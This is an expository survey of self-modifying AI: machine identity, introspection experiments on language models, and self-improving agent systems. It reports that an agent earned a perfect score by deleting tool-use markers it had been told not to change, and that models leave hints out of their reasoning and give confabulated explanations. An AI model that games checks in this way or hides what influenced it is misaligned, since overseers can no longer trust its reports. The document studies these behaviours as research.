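An update that does not commute with a test does not always disturb the system's self-description. Suppose a system has two states, a and b, and one test, D, which gives +1 for a and −1 for b. The update U swaps the two states, so [U, D] is not zero. The update changes a self-description that records the test result, but not one that records only the square of the result, which is 1 in both states. Perrier allows for such cancellations but treats them as exceptional.

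A system has an unconditional identity, in Perrier's sense, only if its states can be divided into two groups that U, D and R all respect. The theorem does not establish Perrier's claim that a system has no such division while it is changing its own tests. A counterexample adds a third state, c, which the update leaves unchanged, and puts a and b in one group and c in the other. The update swaps a and b within their group, and the test moves nothing between groups, so the division survives even though the update disturbs the test.

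Perrier's argument better supports the weaker conclusion that a self-modifying system's identity may depend on which features someone chooses to hold constant. People already make that choice for ordinary software when they track its versions in an outside record. Such a record could track a self-modifying system even if the system's description of itself changed completely.

Like Koch, Perrier requires the part that makes a change to stay the same only while the change takes place. A later change can alter it. Perrier lists the Gödel machine among systems that keep their standard of proof fixed, but Schmidhuber's design lets a proven rewrite replace even the proof searcher, so the standard is fixed only until a proof allows the machine to replace it. The two arguments therefore rule out only a machine that changes every part of itself in a single step while also judging that step. A machine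 could still change every part of itself over several steps, or all at once without judging the change.

### Transformative choices

People face a version of this problem in what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. One example in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is becoming a parent, which a person cannot fully imagine beforehand.

Suppose a woman who values her free time rates life with a child at 4 out of 10 and life without one at 6. If she had a child, she might come to rate them at 8 and 3. She would then prefer life with a child, although she now prefers life without one. To choose between the two sets of preferences, she needs some further standard, such as giving equal weight to her present and future selves.

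Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. This aim is also a standard, and it has to stay fixed while the woman decides. It can change after the birth, since a tired parent may no longer care about self-discovery. Her case therefore fits Koch's claim that the standard has to be fixed only during the judgement.

Critics of Paul reply that the woman could ask parents who were once like her, or look at surveys of their satisfaction. This gives her evidence about how she is likely to feel, but the parents answer with the preferences they have now. A machine could get evidence closer to its own case by giving a copy of itself the new criterion and watching what the copy does. If the copy reports that the new criterion is excellent, its report has the same weakness as the parents' answers, because the copy is judging the criterion by that same criterion.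 Unlike the woman, the original machine can read the copy's full record, judge it by the old criterion, and delete the copy.

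## What language models can report about their own processing

A system that changes itself needs accurate information about how it currently works, whether it tests each change or tries to prove it safe. Language models seem to provide this information. If you ask a chatbot why it recommended one book over another, it will write a fluent paragraph about what it took into account. Researchers have begun experiments to test whether such explanations describe anything that happened inside the program.

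### Why a fluent answer proves nothing

A language model learns by predicting text, much of which people wrote about their own minds in diaries, interviews, novels and advice columns. The most likely continuation of "I chose this because" is a reason that a person might give. A model can write that reason whether or not the reason influenced its choice. Developers also train a model on answers about itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that a model might correctly call itself a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) only because its training included that answer.

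According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their choices using shared theories. A language model has also learned these theories, so it can explain human-like behaviour plausibly without any information about itself.

Singh and colleagues therefore apply two tests for introspection. The first is privileged access, which a report lacks if anyone could have worked it out from the input alone. The second, which they call second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

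A system can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations exceeds a threshold. The message would be accurate, and it would depend on something that no reader of the conversation could see. But the rule, like a smoke alarm, would respond to a signal without representing anything about itself. This rule and a genuine self-monitor could produce identical reports, so Singh and colleagues argue that researchers will eventually need evidence about how the model produces them. Such evidence is easier to get from a model than from a person because researchers can record and alter every activation in a model.

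### Predicting one's own behaviour

The simplest self-report is a statement of confidence. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could estimate fairly well how likely their answers were to be right, at least for multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. These estimates are useful, but they don't require privileged access, since anyone can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than the terms of an obscure treaty.

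Christopher Ackerman (2025) adapted methods from research on animals to test models without relying on self-reports. In one game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose success rate it has seen. If the model can tell which questions it would get wrong, it should pass those to the teammate. In another game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was. To do well, it has to predict the answer it would have given and choose a different one. Models released since early 2024 showed some ability at both games, though it was coarse and depended on the context. The tests rule out mere imitation of the way people talk about themselves, but they are less effective at ruling out the use of outward signs that a question is hard.

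Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. Models' advantage in predicting themselves did not extend to more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

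This is good evidence of privileged access, but not of second-order computation, because, as Singh and colleagues note, a model could predict its response by simulating it. Similarly, a person who wants to know whether she would laugh at a joke can imagine hearing it and see whether she smiles. This gives her an advantage over a stranger, but it doesn't require any theory or picture of her sense of humour.

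Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could report how they weigh different factors. They trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats on behalf of imaginary characters. Each character had randomly generated weights for attributes such as ceiling height, so common sense about flats would not have helped the models report them. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked for the weights, the models' answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Training the models to report some weights accurately raised the correlation for others to about 0.75.

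These results are not far below those of people who chose homes in the experiments by Morris and colleagues, although the tasks differ. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and recalled them later. People who report long-held preferences may also be recalling stored facts.

Models have done worse when asked about properties they were not trained to report. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical. They compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences, which directly measure its knowledge of the language. If a model could access that knowledge when answering, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no such advantage.

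Song and colleagues raised a similar objection to a report about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Comşa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the model was judging the style of the sentence. When Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low one. A different model could make the same judgement from the same text.

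*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The clearest experimental successes so far came after training that gave models practice at predicting themselves or new preferences to report.

### Reading and steering activations

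Other experiments ask models about their activations directly. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models a series of sentences, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and asked them to label new sentences. To compute a label, they combined the activations for a sentence into one number:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_Dh_D

Here the h values are the activations and the w values are weights the researchers chose. They gave sentences with a high s one label and those with a low s the other. Some of the weights came from a classifier trained to tell morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Others captured the main ways activations differ between sentences. The models predicted the labels well above chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that the models could monitor their own activations.

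Singh and colleagues objected that a model could succeed just by reading the sentences. If the weights come from a classifier for moral violations, a sentence about shouting at a baby will probably get one label and a sentence about comforting a baby the other. To remove this clue, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. The resulting s still described the model's activations but no longer had an obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level a model could reach by always choosing the more common label.

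For the other set of weights, they trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. In a test of conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model reads a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and predicts on a three-level scale how strongly its own processing favours the true answer or the false one. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the names "France" and "Rome", and it also predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

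| Model and quantity predicted | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of false answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers' success shows only that the models could have done the task without looking inward; they may still have done so. The experiment with shuffled labels is stronger evidence against introspection, since looking inward was the only way to succeed and the models could not do it. But that task was hard, because an arbitrary combination of activations may play no part in anything the model does. People cannot report arbitrary combinations of their neurons' activity either.

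Ji-An and colleagues had also claimed that models can control their activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tested this with a procedure modelled on decoded neurofeedback in people. The researchers told a model to maximise a score while writing the same sentence 50 times. After each attempt, a classifier read the model's activations and the model received a score from 0 to 100. In one condition, the score rose when the activations looked more positive in sentiment (or more moral, or more like those for a true statement). In another, it rose when they looked less so, and in a third it was random. The instructions did not reveal what the score measured.

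Of 120 comparisons across four open models, 45 showed a significant difference in the intended direction. But all effects were small, below half a standard deviation for the activations, and more than half of the significant results came from the sentiment task. Sentiment readings also tended to rise during the sessions in all three conditions, so models rewarded for positive readings would have seen higher scores than models rewarded for negative ones. Text containing a series of high scores might read as praise and push the sentiment readings up further, even if the model had no control over them.

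The researchers designed the test so that a clear success would show privileged control, but a failure would not rule it out. Their result is weak evidence against such control in the models they tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people's brains can change as they practise, while the models' weights stayed fixed and only the conversation grew longer.

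### Injected concepts

Lindsey's method, concept injection, makes it much harder for a model to succeed by reading the input. A transformer processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which updates the activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation:

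h′ = h + αv

where h is the original set of activations in one layer, v is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before using the concept word. This last condition matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own words.

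With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the public versions of the models never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result. Performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

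The experiment provides privileged access by design, because the conversation's text is the same with or without the injection. But Lindsey acknowledges that it gives only indirect evidence of a representation about the model's own state. He argues that answering "yes" takes more than an impulse to write "bread", because the model also has to detect that something about the impulse is unusual.

Singh and colleagues reply that the model may register only that something is unusual, without registering that anyone has altered its activations. They added a third type of trial, the "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. This makes the model's state unusual through ordinary text, without tampering with its activations. They report that four open models often mistook these prompts for injections. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections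 but also reported injections on gaslight trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama still tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened.

Lindsey had a partial answer in another experiment. He injected a concept while a model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what it was "thinking" about. All the Claude models did both tasks better than chance, so injected concepts did not simply get mixed up with the text. But this does not show that the models could tell an injection from a thought that the text had caused. Claude might also pass the gaslight test, but Singh and colleagues could not run it on Claude because researchers outside Anthropic do not have access to its activations.

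In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested whether a model that detects an injection can also identify the injected concept. They used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for one model and 50 for the other.

| Model | Highest detection rate in any layer | Highest rate of naming the right concept in any layer |
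|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. When the models were wrong, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial information about the injected concept, their mistakes should instead have been related to it, as when someone misremembers "violin" as "cello". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is. They suggest that correct guesses come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to write the concept word.

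In another test, the concept word appeared in the conversation before the question. This improved naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, with naming improving more in every layer. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on at least partly different processes.

Even the evidence that models detect injections needs careful interpretation. In some layers, injections made Qwen about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. In a layer where this problem was small, Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers. It reported injections more often than that, and Lederman and Mahowald accept the difference as evidence of introspection. The models may also detect more than they report. When they answered "no", the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal level in the middle layers,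 but later layers suppressed it.

Later work has started to examine the mechanism. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), models had to say which position in the text a researcher had tampered with, or that there had been no tampering. The study finds that the models process information about their internal state and control whether it reaches the answer, and argues that this supports a functional kind of metacognition. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals from its own processing. If so, the anomaly detector may be part of a more general system for self-report. But that study trained its models to introspect, so it leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training.

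### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which asks what makes some of a model's information available for report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculate:

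J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ measures how much the final layer's activations would change if layer ℓ's activations changed slightly. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts to get J_ℓ, leaving out effects specific to any one prompt. Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the model is ready to output if the context calls for them.

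For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split ordinary concept patterns, found by Lindsey's method, into the part that the lens picks up and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical pattern, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder. A model therefore seems able to report only a small share of the information it has about a concept.

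A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When the next word in a passage had to be an adjective, Sonnet 4.5 supplied "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. People similarly follow rules of grammar without putting them into words until somebody asks.

The lens selects patterns for their effect on words, so they are expected to affect what the model says. The finding that the remainder does not is more informative. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited from outside experts, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that models have a privileged set of representations available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these form a unified system.

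The lens may also help explain some of the guesses models make in concept injection experiments. When the researchers began Sonnet 4.5's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the model's most likely guess was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When they injected "lightning" at that earlier stage, the model said "lightning" instead. Even a guess like "apple" or "elephant" might therefore reflect a pattern that was present in the model, though nobody had injected it. But the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, so this result does not show that the model noticed anything.

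Naming a sport passes the test of privileged access, since the choice exists only in the activations, but it doesn't require a representation about that choice. Gurnee and colleagues come closest to finding a second-order representation in a version of Wegner's white bear experiment. They told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" appeared in 82%. In the same model before its training as an assistant, the figures for "fail" words and "damn" were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

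The researchers tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. But the instruction not to think of something might itself evoke the idea of failure, since people who write about such instructions usually go on to describe failing. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare trials where suppression failed with trials where it worked, but it hardly ever worked in this experiment.

### Mistaken explanations

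In a study Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

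The model probably learned to add by practicing predicting answers, and learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson gave much the same account of people. The model also did the addition within its layers, without writing out any steps. In this respect, the process was more like remembering a name than adding on paper.

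Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

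METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later used hints that were too complicated for a model to apply without working through them in writing. The models almost always showed in their reasoning that they had used the hint. Ericsson and Simon draw a similar distinction in their account of verbal reports: people can report the steps that pass through working memory but have to guess at the rest. Written reasoning is also more than a report, because the model uses it to produce the answer.

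Chen and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence of how often newer models disclose what influenced them. A model that omits a hint is not necessarily concealing it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites a 2026 study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, who found that reasoning models were less able to control the content of their written reasoning than that of their final answers.

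Models also defend choices they did not make. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between aims such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its answer with the option it usually rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. It argued for factual errors and other obviously wrong answers only 3% of the time, so it was not simply accepting whatever the researchers had written. The lens also showed the word "BUT" much more strongly after the unwanted choice than after a choice the model preferred.

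This looks very much like choice blindness. The word "BUT" is a sign of conflict that the explanation leaves out, just as people's pupils widen after a swap they don't report. Some of those people knew about the swap and went along with it, but the lens does not show whether the model registered the choice as someone else's.

Lindsey's work suggests how a model might decide whether words were its own. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. It seems to have checked the word against its earlier activations. This is a form of self-monitoring, but anyone who can alter those activations can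 mislead the model.

The human and machine errors have a similar form but may have different causes. A confabulating person is sincere, while it is unclear whether a language model can be sincere or insincere. Brain surgery had cut off the split-brain patient's speech areas from the information they needed. A language model may contain the information but not use it in its explanation, because training never rewarded it for doing so. In that case more training could help, as it did for the models that learned to report their decision weights.

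### Consciousness and moral status

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious when its owner represents herself as being in that state. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, a person consciously sees red when she has a suitable thought that she is seeing red. A language model that clearly passed the second-order test would therefore have the general kind of representation that these theories require.

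This would not show that the model was conscious. Rosenthal's higher-order theory requires the thought to seem immediate to the person who has it, not inferred from evidence, and no current experiment tests for that in a machine. Even if the theory is right, a representation whose only content is "something is unusual" might make very little conscious. Many researchers also reject higher-order theories.

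Accuracy also matters less to these theories than to the introspection experiments. Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can be wrong about the state it describes, and says that the person's experience will then match the thought. On that view, a model that wrongly represented itself as thinking of an apple could have the experience of thinking of an apple. An introspection experiment would count a report of that thought as a failure, because it tests whether the model has reliable information about itself. Such information matters for self-modification whether or not the model is conscious.

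Other theories lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. In the external commentary on Gurnee's work, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue that consciousness consists of making information available throughout a system, together with self-monitoring. They see clear signs in Claude that information is made available this way, and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also point to large differences from people, including that Claude has no body, no lasting memories of past events and no activity that continues without input. Butlin and colleagues call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness yet from research on the internals of language models, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models have any subjective experience.

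Some people hope to learn whether a model has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, by asking it about its experiences. How much the answer should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would be in each case:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | suffering) / P(report | no suffering)

Suppose a model that suffers would say so in 90% of conversations of a certain kind. A model that does not suffer but learned from the same human writing might also claim to suffer in 90% of them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the claim doesn't change the odds that the model suffers. Denials can be uninformative for the same reason. If a company trains its models never to claim feelings, a denial reflects that training, whether or not the model has feelings.

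In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed making self-reports more informative by training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, and then asking about experiences. Plunkett's result gives this idea some support, since training models to report some decision weights improved their reports of other weights. But researchers could measure that improvement because they knew the correct weights. Nobody knows the correct answers about a model's pain, so researchers can't test whether the training carries over to those reports. In Lindsey's injection experiments, several of Claude's answers described emotional reactions as well as the injected concept. Lindsey could confirm that the concept was there, but his experiment could not check the emotions.

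Butlin and colleagues suggest that the ability to use information freely in reasoning and action might matter morally even without subjective experience. If so, experiments like Gurnee's would bear directly on whether a model has moral status, without relying on what the model says about its feelings.

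## What current AI systems can change about themselves

Language models give unreliable accounts of their own processing, but engineers have used them to build systems that modify themselves. Some of these systems change only their notes. Others rewrite the code around a model, the model's weights, or the procedure that proposes improvements. Designers have nearly always kept control of the evaluation criterion.

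### Notes and skills

The easiest thing for a language model to change is text. When a model criticises its draft and writes a better one, the system itself stays the same. In a 2023 method called Reflexion, the model also saves lessons from failed attempts and reads them before it tries again. This counts as self-modification only if the stored lessons are considered part of the system, because the model's weights do not change.

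Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores its skills as short programs. It keeps track of what it can do and uses this record to choose what to learn next. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) reports that Voyager did better than versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts. However, Voyager cannot change the method it uses to learn each skill.

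### A program that rewrites its own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions and tools. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that rewrites this code. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it tests each change and does not try to prove that the change is an improvement. It begins with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files, and then repeats four steps:

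1. The system selects an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the agent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The agent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of selecting an agent is proportional to:

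w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working agents already derived from it. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such descendants has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% and has none has a weight of 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to pick it. Weak agents get a chance because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestry included two such dips.

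Strictly speaking, the system that modifies itself is the archive together with the program that runs the loop. No individual agent changes itself, since the original stays in the archive. In other designs, the agent does change itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own running code, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools while it works on a task.

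Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried simpler versions of the loop.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
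| The system always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement because the starting agent made every change, so the system could not get better at changing itself. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The other 11 may have come from agents that were better at modifying themselves, but some of the difference may also reflect spending, since a full run cost about $22,000 and the version with a fixed modifier about $10,000.

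The system selected its best agents for their scores on these tasks, so their results on other tasks are better evidence. On the full Polyglot set, the best agent from the Polyglot run solved 30.7% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9%, although that run didn't use Polyglot tasks. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, where it solved 24.5% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

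The changes were ones a human programmer might make. The system learned to edit part of a file without replacing all of it, make several attempts at a task, and use a model to choose the best one. One agent started again whenever its solution was empty or altered only the tests. The benefits may shrink as models improve, because stronger models need less elaborate code around them.

Only 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. The system discarded the others, which had damaged the ability they would need to repair themselves. These failures did little harm because the archive still held their parent agents.

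The language model's weights, the tests, the instructions for diagnosing failures, and the rules for selecting and archiving agents all stay fixed. Keeping the scoring program out of an agent's reach does not fully protect the scoring. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up results for tools it had not run. The agent's code put markers in the record when it really used a tool, and a hidden scoring program checked whether the model had imitated those markers in its own text. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, which were in the code it could edit, despite an instruction not to change them.

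### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because modifying a program is a programming task. An agent that learns to assess research papers does not become better at modifying its own code as a result. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. The system therefore does not need a third agent to improve the meta agent, a fourth to improve the third, and so on.

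The meta agent's first instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can read the test results of earlier versions and knows how many rounds remain. It can change the instructions to the language model, the tools, the memory and the order of operations. It cannot change the language model itself, the test tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents.

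On Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, so it was no better at programming than its predecessor. The researchers then had it learn two other tasks in the same run. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns. After training on reward functions for walking, the system had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score over five runs on tasks held back for the final test.

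| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement, because the starting agent failed by giving answers in the wrong format. An agent that accepted nearly every paper would have been right about half the time, so a score of 0.71 is about 20 percentage points better than a trivial strategy. Hyperagents also did not reliably beat the version that people had adapted. Their main achievement was matching it without anyone rewriting the improvement procedure for the new tasks.

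To find out whether the meta agent had learned something general, the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept it fixed while it produced 50 new task agents, and measured:

improvement = best new agent's score − starting agent's score

The median improvement was 0.62 with the experienced meta agent and the original task agent, 0.10 with the original meta agent and the experienced task agent, and zero with both originals. This suggests that mostly skill at improving agents carried over. However, when everything could change for 200 rounds, systems that began with the experienced agents reached 0.64 and systems that began from scratch reached 0.61, which is not a reliable difference. Earlier experience saved time but may not have raised the level the systems eventually reached. Progress in these experiments slowed to a halt within a few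 hundred rounds.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to records that the meta agents had learned to keep. One meta agent wrote a program to track scores across versions. In its notes, it described version 55 as accurate but too harsh on papers, and version 66 as far too lenient, with an acceptance rate of 94%. It then wrote stricter criteria for the next version. In another case, the system detected that it was accepting 99% of papers and corrected the bias, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. The researchers did not test the system without these records to see how much they had helped.

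### Updating a model's own weights

Both of those systems leave the language model unchanged. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, describes SEAL, a method in which a model helps to update its own weights. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", which is training material for itself and can include instructions for the training. A separate program trains the model on this material and then tests it. The model learns to write better self-edits from the ones that led to good scores.

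This counts as self-modification only if the system includes the training program. The model supplies the training material, but the program changes the weights, and people chose the training method and how to score it. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. Part of the evaluation would then happen within the system.

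Each self-edit in SEAL takes about 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to train and test a whole model. Evaluating 1,000 candidates one after another would take about 8 to 12½ hours. The model also gets worse at earlier tasks as self-edits accumulate, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. SEAL's training did not reward the model for retaining what it had already learned.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) measures this loss for a different way of writing updates into a model. The model learned four sets of 500 facts in turn, and after the last it retained 31% of its initial recall of the first set. Each update also reduced the room for new learning to about 82.5% of what it had been. After 12 updates, about 10% (0.825¹²) would remain unless the system found some way to consolidate what it had learned.

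A model forgets less during an update if it rehearses what it already knows. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the pre-update model writes questions and answers, and the training program mixes them with the new material. The updated model keeps more of its old skills and still learns the new ones, though an average score can hide the loss of a particular skill. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that forgetting is avoidable if a model rehearses and has enough capacity. Most of its experiments taught a single new task to models with no more than 46 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about a large model that updates itself hundreds of times.

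Another approach is to make forgetting part of the score. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) rewards updates for what they add and penalises them for what they erase, while the model learns where in its weights to store new information. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) first consolidates memories, then trains the model on material it generates, and reports less forgetting. People still decide how much a lost skill should count against a new one.

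In a more direct method, the model chooses the changes to its weights itself, rather than leaving them to a training program as SEAL does. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed one of its own failures and edited the weights responsible, after which it did significantly better on 490 problems it had not seen. In one version of the experiment, the model tried each edit on practice problems and could undo it. The improvement alone does not show that the model introspected, because a model that can open its own weights as a file can inspect and edit them as an engineer would.

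### Changing what counts as an improvement

*Third Eye* (2026) finds that the value of a weight update immediately after training can differ from its value after another update. A system that keeps whatever scores best immediately may therefore keep an update that turns out badly later, or reject one that would have been a better basis for further updates. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes longer-term effects into account by judging an agent partly by its descendants, though its designers, rather than the system itself, chose this criterion.

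In an additional experiment, the Hyperagents system could rewrite the rule for selecting parents, the existing agents from which it builds new ones. It started by choosing at random and soon reinvented a standard method that balances high scores against unexplored options. The median score across paper decisions and robot rewards was 0.43 with random selection, 0.49 with the rules the system wrote, and 0.53 with the rule people had designed. None of these differences was statistically significant. The scores the system used to select parents still came from a fixed test.

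Models that grade themselves come closer to changing their own standard. In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on its own ratings of its answers. Each update could change how the model rated the next set of answers, so its effective standard could drift. However, people had written the rating instructions, and the model did not choose a new standard and adopt it. In Koch's terms, this might be a blind change to the evaluation criterion, but it is not a reflexive one, which has not been established in machines.

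### Whether agents need their own metacognition

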